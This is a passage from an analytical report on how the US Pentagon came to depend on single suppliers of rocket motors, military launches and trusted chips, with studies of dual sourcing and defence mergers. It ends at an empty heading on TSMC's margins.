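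If the monopolist licenses a competitor in advance, competition will hold the later price down. At a price of $12 million, for example, the computer maker gains $3 million and adopts the chip. The monopolist has to share the business, but without the licence it would have had none. Farrell and Gallini show that licensing a competitor can raise the monopolist's profit if customers' set-up costs are large. If those costs are small, the monopolist can usually do as well without doing so.

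Intel's early licensing to AMD is the best-known example of a chipmaker licensing a second supplier. IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, launched in 1981, and wanted a second supplier. In 1982 Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement to exchange chip designs, and AMD then made Intel's 8086 and 80286 processors. By 1985, when Intel introduced the next model, the 80386, computer makers and their customers had invested heavily in software that ran on Intel's designs. Intel did not share the 80386 design with AMD, which took the dispute to arbitration and developed its own version. That version did not reach the market until 1991.

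The theory explains both decisions. Intel needed a competitor while customers were deciding whether to adopt its processors, but not once they had committed. The customers had relied on a licence that did not give them a second source for the next generation of processors.

Dick (1992), in *An Efficiency Explanation for Why Firms Second*, offers another reason for such agreements. A company unsure how many chips it will sell doesn't need a factory built for the highest possible demand if a partner can supply some of them. Buyers then face fewer shortages and often lower prices. Dick found that data from the semiconductor industry fitted this explanation. Both his explanation and Farrell and Gallini's could be true, since a single licence could reassure customers and provide spare capacity.

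### Missiles made by two companies

The Pentagon has split production of many missiles between two companies, which has let researchers test the effects. General Dynamics had developed the airframe for the Tomahawk cruise missile, and McDonnell Douglas had developed the guidance system. From 1982, the Pentagon arranged for each company to build the complete missile and compete for the larger share of each year's order. Officials expected this to save more than $500 million.

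These expectations rested on reports by analysts in the 1970s that competition lowered prices by an average of 35 to 37 per cent. Savings of that size would more than cover the learning penalty on an 80 per cent curve, but some of the estimates left out the cost of setting up the competition.

Later work was less favourable to dual sourcing. Boger, Greer and Liao (1989), in *Competitive Weapon Systems Acquisition*, concluded that using two sources for major weapons had raised the government's costs almost as often as it had lowered them. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a student paper at Virginia Tech, examined prices for four missile programmes and found that all had lost money. It attributed much of the difference between the companies' prices to their production rates.

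An earlier paper from the same university, *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988), looked at five subsystems of the Sidewinder air-to-air missile. The original supplier cut its prices faster after a second one arrived, and the newcomer's prices were competitive immediately. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because competition can lower a supplier's prices without saving enough to pay for the second production line.

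*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* helps to explain why results vary. Two companies that know each other's costs can easily end up sharing the orders at high prices, whereas uncertainty makes them bid harder. Competition should therefore work better for complex missiles than for simple ones, the opposite of what Pentagon policy had assumed. The data supported this theory. Simple missiles showed no apparent savings from a second source, but the average complex missile had lower unit costs by the seventh year. The Pentagon therefore had to wait a long time for any benefit, and a programme that ended early would not have recovered the cost of the second source.

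All these studies have to estimate what the missiles would have cost from one supplier, usually by extending the first supplier's early prices along a learning curve. *Measuring the effectiveness of competition in defense procurement*, a survey of this research, criticises the studies for assuming behaviour that makes little sense for a contractor. A company that expects a competitor may set its early prices differently from one that does not, so those prices are a poor guide to what it would have charged as a permanent sole source. Many studies also treated each programme separately, with only a handful of data points for each.

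The Pentagon tended to use dual sourcing where it expected savings, because the order was large, the supplier's price looked high or another company already had most of the skills. Savings on those programmes are therefore likely to be larger than the Pentagon would get by splitting every order. Measured savings can also be too high if officials bring in a competitor after an unusually bad year, because prices may improve afterwards even if the competitor has no effect.

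### The fighter engines

In the Air Force's engine competition of the 1980s, Pratt & Whitney and GE offered different engines for the same aircraft. This went further than most dual sourcing, such as that in the missile programmes, where the second company usually built the first one's design. IDA found very few formal competitions between different weapons that could replace each other.

Pratt & Whitney's F100 powered both of the Air Force's new fighters, the F-15 and the F-16. The engine was prone to stalls and wore out faster than expected, and the Air Force was unhappy with the company's response. From 1979 the Air Force paid GE to develop a competing engine, later called the F110, from an engine GE had already designed for the B-1 bomber. In February 1984 the Air Force gave GE 120 of the 160 engines in the first competitive order. By then Pratt & Whitney had offered a more durable version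 of the F100 and better warranties. The two companies competed for a share of each later order.

Splitting an order 75 to 25 instead of equally reduces the learning penalty on an 80 per cent curve only slightly, from 25 to 21 per cent. Even so, GAO told Congress in 2007 that the first four years of the F-16 engine competition had saved nearly 30 per cent on buying the engines and about 21 per cent over their whole lives. These figures compare actual costs with the programme's earlier estimates, so they share the weakness of the missile studies. Conditions were also unusually good for competition, because the first supplier was performing badly, the second had a partly developed engine, and the Air Force wanted thousands of engines.

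Congress wanted to repeat this success with the F-35. Pratt & Whitney was developing the main engine, the F135, and the Pentagon also paid GE and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative, the F136. In 2006 the Pentagon proposed ending the F136 to save money, but Congress kept funding it. GAO estimated in 2007 that continuing would cost another $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that competition would have to save 10.3 to 12.3 per cent to recover this. GAO thought it was reasonable to expect savings of that size given the earlier engine competition, but the Pentagon's own cost analysts were more doubtful.

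The Pentagon cancelled the F136 in April 2011, and that December GE and Rolls-Royce gave up their plan to continue developing it at their own expense. About $3 billion had already been spent on the engine and could not be recovered, so the Pentagon had to compare the remaining cost, which it estimated at $2.9 billion, with savings that might not arrive for many years. The two engines never competed for a production order, so the case cannot show whether GAO or the Pentagon was right about prices.

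Neither estimate included the value of having a second engine if the first failed. In June 2014, an F-35's F135 engine caught fire as the jet was preparing to take off in Florida. Early the next month, the Pentagon grounded the entire fleet for inspection because every F-35 used the same engine.

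## Three histories of dependence on one supplier

The US government came to depend on one supplier for at least part of what it needed of three other products, all with longer histories than the cancelled F-35 engine: solid rocket motors for missiles, rockets for launching military satellites, and secure chips for weapons and intelligence equipment. In each case, it then looked for another supplier.

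### How the makers of rocket motors dwindled

A solid rocket motor is a case filled with rubbery propellant that, once lit, burns and drives hot gas out through a nozzle. A missile with one can sit ready to fire for years. In 2022 about 40 American missile designs used solid rocket motors, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) antitrust complaint *In the Matter of Lockheed Martin Corporation and Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc*. The motors range from about 3 inches across to more than 40, and engineers design each one for a particular missile.

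SpaceNews (2018) reported that orders for intercontinental missiles kept seven makers of solid rocket motors in business during the Cold War. Demand collapsed in the 1990s and fell again when NASA retired the Space Shuttle, which used solid rocket boosters. The United States had six makers in 1995 and two in 2017, according to GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors* (2017). Most of the others disappeared through mergers. Alliant Techsystems (ATK) bought Thiokol in 2001, and Aerojet bought the motor business of Atlantic Research in 2003. United Technologies instead closed its California plant after an explosion.

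The Pentagon told GAO that it favoured competition but that its orders could sustain only two motor makers. One maker estimated that the industry's suppliers of materials and parts had also fallen, from about 5,000 to 1,000 in 20 years. The Pentagon was starting so few new missile programmes that young engineers had little chance to design a motor, and in 2016 it began funding a four-year project to give them practice.

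The Pentagon still had two makers of missile motors, but usually only one for any given missile, because changing the motor of an existing missile was, in the FTC's words, "prohibitively expensive". Aerojet was also the only proven American maker of the small thrusters that steer missile-defence interceptors.

### Northrop, Boeing and the single bid for Sentinel

In June 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, the larger of the two motor makers, for $7.8 billion. There were still two motor makers, but one now belonged to a company that competed with its own customers to build missiles. The FTC (2018) required Northrop to sell motors to rival missile builders without discrimination and to keep those rivals' secrets from its own missile teams. The Pentagon would appoint an officer to check that Northrop complied.

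The FTC normally dislikes remedies that regulate a company's conduct without changing its structure. It made an exception because the defence industry has a single buyer, which could watch Northrop closely.

The first large test came the following year. The Air Force wanted a replacement for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. It had dropped Lockheed Martin from the competition in 2017, leaving only Boeing and Northrop, and Boeing withdrew in July 2019. *Boeing drops from next generation ICBM competition* (Air Force Times, 2019) quotes the letter in which Boeing gave its reasons. Northrop did not sign the agreement protecting Boeing's information until 3 July, 13 months after the settlement, and Boeing said it no longer had time to negotiate a competitive price for motors. It did not think Aerojet alone could supply them all. The Air Force had offered to consider a joint bid, but Boeing replied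 that Northrop had no reason to put effort into one when it could win by itself.

Boeing had an interest in blaming the rules for a contest it might have lost anyway. One analyst read the withdrawal as a sign that Boeing feared Northrop would bid very low. Another, Todd Harrison of CSIS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Northrop's dominance could in the end benefit the Air Force. But Boeing did identify a weakness in the FTC's remedy. Even if the order stopped Northrop from charging Boeing more for a motor than it charged its own missile team, Boeing's payment would be a real cost, while a payment between two Northrop divisions would stay inside the company. Northrop disclosed that October that the FTC was investigating whether it had complied with the order.

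In 2019, a general said he was counting on competition to save "billions" over the life of the Air Force's next ICBM. Northrop was the sole bidder and won the $13.3 billion development contract in September 2020 (Air Force Times, *Northrop wins the Air Force's contest for next gen ICBMs*, 2020). Reif's *Air Force Awards New ICBM Contract* (2020) noted continuing concern about the lack of a competitor. The Department of Defense's list of strategic missile makers for 2020 includes Boeing and Lockheed Martin but not Northrop.

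In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the missile programme, now called Sentinel, would cost about $141 billion, 81 per cent more than the 2020 estimate, and withdrew its approval for development. It traced most of the increase to silos, cables and launch centres, which Boeing would also have had to build, so the lack of a second bidder does not explain the whole increase. The lack of a rival mattered more when officials reviewed the programme, because no second company had a design ready to take over.

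The first Sentinel missiles were originally due in 2029. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to decide on a new approval by the end of 2026. New cost figures were still not ready in September (*USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, Aviation Week), and in early December an official described the approval as near (*As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, Wolfe, 2026).

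### Who should own Aerojet

In December 2020 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, the last independent maker, for $4.4 billion. The FTC sued to stop the purchase in January 2022.

The FTC argued that the purchase would change Aerojet's incentives. An independent Aerojet helped every bidder for a missile contract, because it benefited whichever company won, as long as the winner used its motor. Under Lockheed's ownership it would have reason to favor Lockheed's bids, since a missile builder's profit on a whole weapon is almost always larger than a supplier's profit on the motor. Without refusing to sell, Lockheed could give a rival's project weaker engineers or let the schedule slip a little at one of dozens of milestones, and the Pentagon would struggle to prove anything. All three teams that had competed to design a new interceptor against long-range missiles relied on Aerojet's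 steering thrusters. The FTC also alleged that Lockheed wanted Aerojet partly because it feared what would happen if a competitor got control of the company first.

Lockheed abandoned the purchase in February 2022, before any judge had ruled. In July 2023 L3Harris, mainly an electronics company, bought Aerojet for $4.7 billion. L3Harris did not compete to build the large missiles that used Aerojet's motors, so the objection to Lockheed's purchase hardly applied. The FTC's lawsuit stopped a missile builder from buying Aerojet but did not increase the number of motor makers.

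### New motor makers since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 sharply raised demand for missiles, and new companies began to offer motors. The best known are Anduril, Ursa Major and X-Bow, all backed by venture capital. General Dynamics is also preparing to make motors for GMLRS, an Army artillery rocket that Lockheed Martin builds.

Ursa Major said it had taken a long-range Army motor from a blank sheet to a test in four months (Losey, 2024, *Ursa Major tests long-range rocket motor for Army as firm eyes growth*). Qualification takes much longer, because the maker has to show that every motor will behave the same way after years in storage and in any weather. Ursa Major planned to begin qualifying motors in 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026, *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch*).

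That autumn two newcomers won contracts to develop and qualify motors, but neither contract was an order for production motors. In October the Navy awarded Ursa Major $137 million for work on motors for two new missiles, according to Singsit (2026), in *Ursa Major wins $137m US contract for CAAM and NMM rocket motors*. News of X-Bow's agreement, worth up to $69.7 million for a booster, came two days later, and Singsit (2026), in *X-Bow wins $70m US Navy solid rocket motor booster contract*, described it as a prototype deal. Anduril opened a factory in Mississippi in 2025 with a target of 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. Yet in December 2026 it hired Ursa Major to design and make a mid-sized motor, according to The NoCo Herald's *Anduril awards Berthoud's Ursa Major contract for mid-sized solid rocket motor* (2026), so the newcomers are not all covering the same sizes.

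Meanwhile L3Harris, the established maker, was winning much larger production contracts. In September 2026 it received $4.7 billion to increase output for Patriot interceptors (Giangreco, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, 2026). Two weeks later it won a seven-year, $6 billion contract for the THAAD interceptor (SatNews, *L3Harris Awarded $6 Billion Seven-Year Contract to Expand THAAD Missile Defense Propulsion*, 2026). Together the two deals are worth about 50 times as much as the two Navy awards. In October L3Harris opened a plant in Arkansas designed to double its existing capacity (Singsit, *L3Harris opens Arkansas rocket motor facility to expand GMLRS output*, 2026). The Pentagon needed missiles quickly, and only a qualified maker could supply the motors. But each long contract also leaves less work for a newcomer that qualifies in 2028.

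A newcomer may also depend on the same suppliers as the companies it wants to replace. One American company, AMPAC, makes all the country's ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of most solid propellant. In October 2025 an explosion killed 16 people at a Tennessee explosives plant that supplied Aerojet, Northrop and the Norwegian motor maker Nammo. L3Harris chief executive Chris Kubasik said that a third or fourth motor maker would call the same suppliers and "have to get to the back of the line". Kubasik had a reason to discourage competitors, but Anduril's head of growth for motors partly agreed, telling Breaking Defense that the supply base could support three or four large makers but not everyone now trying.

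Replacing even a minor ingredient is slow. A propellant has 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients. A Nammo engineer explained that if the maker of one aluminium powder closes, Nammo must redevelop the propellant with another powder and then requalify it, and perhaps also the motor and the whole missile. Helicon, a small Florida company, wants to become the second source of a binder that most motors use. It expected to need 18 months to two years after its funding arrived, but in January 2026 it had not yet received a promised $15 million from the Pentagon.

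Congress's 2025 budget bill provided $742 million for motor makers and their suppliers, including $400 million for emerging firms and $100 million for a second source of motors for Navy missiles. In 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business, which the company planned to spin off and list on the stock market. AFCEA's *The Pentagon Spent Decades Consolidating the Defense Industry*, an opinion article by a defence software executive, welcomed the plan as a way to create more independent companies and pay for more than 70 new buildings. A separate motor company would resemble the old Aerojet, but the Pentagon would own part of it while deciding how much to buy from its competitors.

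In *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a CSIS study that Raytheon, Ursa Major and X-Bow helped to fund, Rumbaugh and Karako name cyclical demand as one of the main obstacles to higher output. Demand for missiles has surged and then fallen before, so a company that builds a factory at the peak may have too little work for it later. In *Slow Burn*, Hoffmann (2026) wrote in late November that whether the supplier base was really becoming more diverse would depend on qualification, the newcomers' own supply chains and how long both took. Several major missiles still relied on one motor supplier.

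### Military space launch

The Air Force went from two rocket suppliers to one and back to two. In the 1990s it was paying for a new generation of large rockets and had planned to choose a single winner. It decided to support two after forecasts of a boom in commercial satellites, since private customers seemed likely to cover much of the cost of a second rocket. In 1998 it gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each towards development and divided the first 28 launches between them. The boom was over before Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed's Atlas V first flew in 2002, which left two expensive production lines sharing a few government launches a year.

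In 2005 the companies proposed to put both rockets into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The FTC concluded that this would harm competition, but the Pentagon supported it because it feared that one of the companies would otherwise leave the business and stop offering its rocket. The FTC approved the venture with conditions, and ULA began operating in December 2006. The Air Force then had only one seller, but it still had two rockets, so a fault in one would not necessarily delay every satellite launch.

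ULA was reliable and expensive. The Air Force paid it for each rocket, plus roughly $1 billion a year to keep its staff and launch sites ready. In 2014 ULA put its average price at $225 million a launch. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wanted the work, told a Senate committee that the real figure was $380 million. The two figures included different costs, and the readiness payments made it hard for outsiders to work out what one launch cost.

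Musk had founded SpaceX in 2002 with about $100 million of his own money. Its first small rocket failed three times before it reached orbit in September 2008. By then NASA had become the company's most important backer. In 2006 it chose SpaceX to develop a cargo service to the International Space Station, eventually paying $396 million as the company met agreed milestones. In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of cash, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. The Falcon 9 rocket first flew in June 2010. NASA later estimated that SpaceX had developed it for about $300 million, and that using NASA's own methods would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

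Flying cargo for NASA did not qualify the rocket to carry a military satellite, which can cost more than $1 billion. In 2013 the Air Force and SpaceX agreed on a certification plan that required three successful flights of an improved Falcon 9 and a long review of the design, the factory and the company's procedures. SpaceX completed the third flight in January 2014, but the Air Force did not certify the rocket until May 2015. Meanwhile, the Air Force had ordered some three dozen rocket cores from ULA in one block, which would have filled much of the schedule for years. SpaceX sued, then dropped the case in January 2015 after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

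In April 2016 SpaceX won its first contract under the programme, to launch a GPS satellite for $82.7 million. The Air Force said this was about 40 per cent less than it had been paying. ULA did not bid, but it cut the starting price of its Atlas V to $109 million that year. It lost the next GPS launch to a SpaceX bid of $96.5 million.

Later prices were higher. In April 2025 the Space Force, which had taken over military launches, divided 54 of its most demanding upcoming missions among three companies. Dividing each company's award by its number of missions gives the average price per mission.

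| Company | Missions | Expected value | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $212 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $341 million |

These missions include heavier satellites and harder orbits than a GPS launch, so the figures do not show that SpaceX more than doubled its price for the same service. But the increase suggests that SpaceX bid low in 2016 partly to enter the market. SpaceX was still the cheapest of the three companies, though each had a different mix of missions.

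### What let SpaceX in

NASA's money came first and probably mattered most. NASA needed a rocket for itself, and the same rocket could carry military satellites, so the Pentagon got a second supplier without paying for most of the development. The Pentagon spent roughly $60 million on certification. It can't share development costs this way for a Patriot missile's motor, because no civilian agency needs one.

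Private capital mattered too. NASA had picked a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, on similar terms in 2006, but ended the agreement the next year after the company failed to raise the private money it had promised. Commercial demand had not been enough to support two rocket companies around 2000, but a decade later it gave SpaceX enough flights to spread its costs and prove its reliability. SpaceX launched its first large commercial communications satellite in December 2013, and that flight also counted towards the three the Air Force wanted to see.

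Politics also helped. The Atlas V used a Russian engine, and after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted further purchases, which made finding an alternative urgent. Reusable boosters, for which SpaceX is now best known, played little part at this stage, because SpaceX did not land one until December 2015, seven months after certification.

SpaceX's entry gave the government a choice of rockets but also a new leading supplier. SpaceX carried out just over half of the world's orbital launches in 2024. ULA's new rocket, the Vulcan, was years late and was not certified until March 2025, and the Space Force moved several GPS satellites from ULA to SpaceX to avoid waiting. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA relied on to carry astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Space Force limits this kind of dependence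 for military satellites by reserving some launches for other companies. Blue Origin received its seven missions before its rocket had been certified. The Space Force therefore pays more for some launches than the cheapest bidder would charge, but it keeps alternative suppliers in business.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on IBM

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third. By the time the Pentagon relied mainly on IBM, and later GlobalFoundries, for secure chips, it accounted for about 1 per cent of the market or less.

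For many purposes that did not matter, because a weapon can use ordinary commercial chips, but some chips need more protection. A hostile engineer in the factory could copy a secret design, or add a few transistors that make the chip fail on command, and nobody may be able to find them among the millions of others. The National Security Agency (NSA) once ran its own chip factory at Fort Meade in Maryland for this reason, but it could not keep paying for new process nodes to make only a few thousand chips at a time.

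In October 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, ordered the department to secure a trusted supply of chips, which led to the Trusted Foundry programme. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA signed a contract with IBM worth up to $600 million over ten years. IBM made government chips at its plants in Vermont and New York State, on the same lines as its commercial chips, with security-cleared staff and controls on who could see a design. This let the Pentagon use an advanced factory without having to order enough chips to keep it busy. The programme later accredited dozens of other companies to design, package and test chips or to make older kinds, but IBM was its only supplier for advanced processes.

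This was a sensible answer to the problem of small orders, but it gave the Pentagon very little influence. The contract was worth at most $60 million a year over ten years. IBM's chip business lost about $700 million in 2013, so no plausible increase in military orders would have persuaded IBM to keep it.

### The sale to GlobalFoundries and the end at 7 nm

In July 2015, IBM transferred its chip business and two plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The plants were the Pentagon's only source of advanced trusted chips. American officials reviewed the sale for national security risks and let it go ahead. They had few other options because IBM was determined to get rid of the plants. The plants kept their accreditation, and in 2016 the Pentagon signed a new agreement with GlobalFoundries that ran to 2023.

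The sale did not interrupt supply, but it made the Pentagon's future access depend on GlobalFoundries' plans. In August 2018 the company stopped developing its 7 nm process because it had too few customers for it. Military programmes could still get the chips they were already buying, but the Pentagon lost its path to anything newer than 32 nm. That was the most advanced process the accredited plants offered to military designers, and it was well behind the commercial leading edge. Among the alternatives, TSMC and Samsung were foreign companies with their newest factories in Asia, and Intel had little experience of making chips for others.

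Even the older supply was affected when GlobalFoundries agreed in 2019 to sell the former IBM plant in New York State to another chipmaker, ON Semiconductor, and the Pentagon had to arrange to move production of some of its chips. In February 2021 GlobalFoundries agreed to run an important 45 nm process at its newer factory in the same state, with the first deliveries due in 2023. Moving this existing process took about four years, even though both plants had belonged to the same company, the supplier cooperated and no competitor interfered. In September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion.

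The US government turned to Intel for leading-edge chips. A programme called RAMP-C, begun in 2021, paid Intel and several partners to prepare military and commercial designs for Intel's forthcoming 18A process. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion more to make secure chips. Intel started volume production on 18A in Arizona in 2025, seven years after GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes. But it started with its own laptop processors, and a weapon designer still has to adapt a chip to the process and qualify the result.

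The Pentagon also relaxed its requirement that chips come from a trusted factory, as a buyer sometimes can when it cannot change its supplier. It began to develop ways of checking chips from factories it did not trust, by inspecting samples and monitoring each step of production. The F-35 already carried programmable chips that TSMC had made for the American designer Xilinx.

### What prolonged the dependence and what ended it

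| | Rocket motors | Military launch | Trusted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Too few missile orders to sustain more makers | Commercial demand collapsed, and the government approved a joint venture | Each new node cost more than military orders could support |
| Dependence began | Two makers by 2017, usually one for each missile | December 2006 | 2004 |
| Search for an alternative | New companies since about 2022 | SpaceX, with NASA's support from 2006 | Intel, from 2021 |
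| Position reached | Newcomers still qualifying in late 2026 | Certified in May 2015, first GPS launch in December 2018 | Commercial production in 2025, military chips still to follow |
| Main obstacle | Requalification and shared suppliers | Certification and block orders for ULA | Small orders |

The three histories are easiest to compare by how long it takes to replace a supplier. After ULA was created, the Air Force waited eight and a half years for a certified rival and twelve for that rival to launch a GPS satellite. The newer motor makers have had about four years and far more money than SpaceX had at that stage, but they are not yet a general alternative. None of the three histories includes a replacement in under five years, even though a test motor took four months.

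Other buyers' money seems to have mattered more than the Pentagon's own in these three cases. The Pentagon's market share does not by itself explain the results. The Pentagon buys nearly all American missile motors and could have kept more makers in business, but it did not order enough to do so. Its chip orders were too small to sway IBM or GlobalFoundries. The newcomer succeeded in launch, where the Pentagon was a large customer among several.

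That favours AI chips, where private demand is enormous and growing. But switching suppliers is harder for a chip designer, who has to redo much of a processor's layout, than for a satellite owner, who can change rockets with some months of work on the fittings and the flight plan. A new foundry also has to match the most advanced manufacturing process in the world, whereas SpaceX could build a cheaper rocket with technology that was largely decades old.

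Three cases are too few to show how much each of these differences matters. All three are American, and people remember them because the dependence became a public problem. Such a list would omit a product for which the Pentagon quietly found a second source in two years, or one that a sole source has supplied well for decades. The launch history depends on a single unusual company. Kistler had the same sponsor, a similar agreement and the same potential customers, but it failed, so a study done in 2007 might have concluded that no new company could enter the market.

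## What concentration did to prices and supply

Long dependence on one supplier does the most harm if the supplier overcharges or cannot deliver enough. The best evidence on prices comes from the defence mergers of the 1990s, which concentrated some of the Pentagon's markets much more than others. No comparable study exists for AI chips, but TSMC's accounts and the competition for its capacity provide rougher evidence.

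### How Carril and Duggan isolated the effect of mergers

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, used a database of Pentagon contracts worth at least $25,000. It contains 4.3 million contract actions (new awards and later changes) for the financial years 1985 to 2001. They sorted these into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships and research, and calculated the HHI for each market in each year.

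Simply comparing concentrated markets with less concentrated ones could mislead. A company might find a cheaper way to build something, win most of the orders, and then receive contracts without competition because nobody could match it. Concentration and uncompetitive contracts would rise together, although neither had caused the other.

Carril and Duggan looked only at concentration caused by four mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes and the defence business of Texas Instruments. For each market, they calculated how much a merger would raise the HHI if nothing else changed. When companies with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, their contribution to the HHI goes from *a*² + *b*² to (*a* + *b*)², a rise of 2*ab*. The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta affected three markets very differently.

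| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Predicted rise in HHI | Actual rise in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 210 | about 400 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 189 | about 300 |
| Weapons (mainly guns) | 0.02% | 20.68% | 1 | about 60 |

If mergers changed how the Pentagon bought things, contracts for missiles should have changed more than contracts for guns. But companies may have chosen to merge in markets where they already expected less competition. Carril and Duggan checked this using Lockheed Martin's failed attempt to buy Northrop Grumman in 1998. The markets that the purchase would have concentrated did not become less competitive, which suggests that the completed mergers caused the loss of competition elsewhere.

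### Less competition, but no measured rise in cost

The table shows the estimated effect of a merger between two companies that each have 10 per cent of a market, which adds 200 points to the HHI. The 95 per cent ranges follow from the standard errors that Carril and Duggan report.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money awarded without competition or after a single bid | 42% | +6.8 points | +1.8 to +11.8 points |
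| Money in fixed-price contracts | 85% | −5.1 points | −9.6 to −0.7 points |
| Total spending in the market | n/a | −9% | −18% to +0.4% |

These are comparisons between markets. Across all Pentagon contracts, the share awarded through competition rose from 70.5 per cent in 1990 to 77.4 per cent in 2000, but the mergers made competition rarer in the markets they affected than it would otherwise have been.

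Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps any savings and pays for overruns. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee, so the taxpayer carries more of the risk. The evidence for a shift to cost-plus contracts is weaker than the evidence on competition. When Carril and Duggan repeated the analysis with invented mergers between randomly chosen contractors, 7.6 per cent of them produced a result for contract type at least as strong as the real one, compared with 4 per cent for competition.

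Officials regard both changes as warning signs of waste, yet spending did not rise. The database records spending but not quantities, so it can't show whether prices rose. If the Pentagon cut an order by a fifth and the price rose 12 per cent, spending would still fall by about 10 per cent.

Carril and Duggan therefore tried two other measures. In the more concentrated markets, officials had to modify fewer contracts after signing them, which suggests fewer costly renegotiations. The costs of 194 major weapons programmes changed in much the same way whether or not the contractor had merged. Mergers were estimated to raise a programme's total cost by 1 to 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent range runs from a decrease of about 9 per cent to an increase of about 13 per cent, so a substantial increase is possible.

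The programme test is also unlikely to detect harm from mergers. The programmes already had a contractor, usually only one, when the merger took place, so the merger usually removed no rival. Higher prices would be more likely in the next competition, when fewer companies could bid, and many of those competitions took place after 2001, when the data end. Carril and Duggan also could not measure quality, and a contractor facing less competition might do less testing instead of charging more.

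In 2022, the Department of Defense said that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and programme prices. Carril and Duggan's results agree with that statement, but the department did not name the studies it meant. It cited Carril and Duggan's paper only for a recent increase in mergers between companies and their suppliers, which the paper did not measure. The department also warned that concentration could make key supplies harder to get and weaken contractors' incentives to innovate.

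Carril and Duggan think the government's power as a buyer is the most likely reason that costs did not rise. Lockheed Martin earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from the US government, and a contractor that exploited one programme could lose the next. The mergers may also have made companies more efficient, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. If buyer power was the reason, the finding offers little reassurance about AI chips, because TSMC has no customer as powerful as the Pentagon.

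### What regulated profit can hide

Some of the Pentagon's power comes from its right to see a contractor's costs. When it negotiates a large contract with a single company, the company usually has to disclose its costs and certify that they are accurate. Officials then work out a reasonable profit, mostly as a percentage of those costs. On cost-plus contracts with a fixed fee, federal rules limit the fee to 15 per cent of estimated cost for research and development and 10 per cent for most other work. Fixed-price contracts have no such limit, but officials use a formula that allows more profit when the company takes more risk.

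These rules limit the profit rate but not the costs to which officials apply it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million to make and the Pentagon allows 10 per cent profit, for a price of $1.1 million. If a contractor without rivals lets its costs drift up to $1.25 million, the price becomes $1.375 million. The contractor's profit rate is still 10 per cent, but it earns $125,000 per missile instead of $100,000. An auditor looking for excessive margins would find nothing wrong. Researchers studying programme costs would notice if costs rose after the merger, but not if competition would have made them fall.

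Market power is easier to see in purchases that the disclosure rules do not cover, including many small ones. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts made by TransDigm, an aerospace supplier that was the only source of many of them, and found excess profit on 46. Such parts are a tiny share of Pentagon spending, but the case suggests that regulation is part of the reason margins on large weapons look ordinary.

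### Why output could not rise quickly

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States made about 14,000 shells a month for its standard 155 mm howitzers. By 2025 it was making about 40,000 a month, and the Army had to postpone its target of 100,000 from October 2025 to 2026. Raytheon, the only maker of the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, said in April 2022 that it could not quickly replace the Stingers sent to Ukraine. The Pentagon had not bought any Stingers for about 18 years, and some parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign electronics in the missile's seeker.

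Halimah Najieb-Locke, then the Pentagon official responsible for the resilience of the industrial base, said at a seminar that depending on fewer contractors after consolidation "impacts everybody's ability to ramp production" (Thropp, 2023).

Mullins disagrees and blames decades of cost-cutting. From the late 1970s, American manufacturers adopted just-in-time production, keeping few parts in reserve and having them delivered as needed. Neither fixed-price nor cost-plus contracts required spare capacity, so contractors had no reason to keep it. The government also shut plants of its own, going from 28 ammunition facilities in 1990 to 13 in 2001, while the number run by contractors fell from 163 to 69. Mullins adds that the Army had run short of ammunition in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and again in 1965, long before the mergers.

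The shell and Stinger cases support Mullins's argument more than Najieb-Locke's. The Army owns the main plants that make and fill the shells, so it chose how much capacity to keep. The Stinger line ran down for lack of American orders, and a second manufacturer would have had no orders either.

But Mullins separates consolidation from cost-cutting too sharply. Closing plants was one of the main ways the mergers of the 1990s were supposed to save money. The half-empty factories that Augustine wanted to combine were also reserve capacity. Contractors that stayed independent would have faced pressure to close them too, but merging made closing them easier.

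Restoring competition would not necessarily bring back spare capacity. If keeping a missile plant idle but ready costs $100 million a year, and the Pentagon buys 1,000 missiles a year, the plant adds $100,000 to the cost of each missile. A company competing on price has a strong reason to close the plant, whether it has one rival or five, unless the Pentagon pays to keep it ready.

### TSMC's margins and prices

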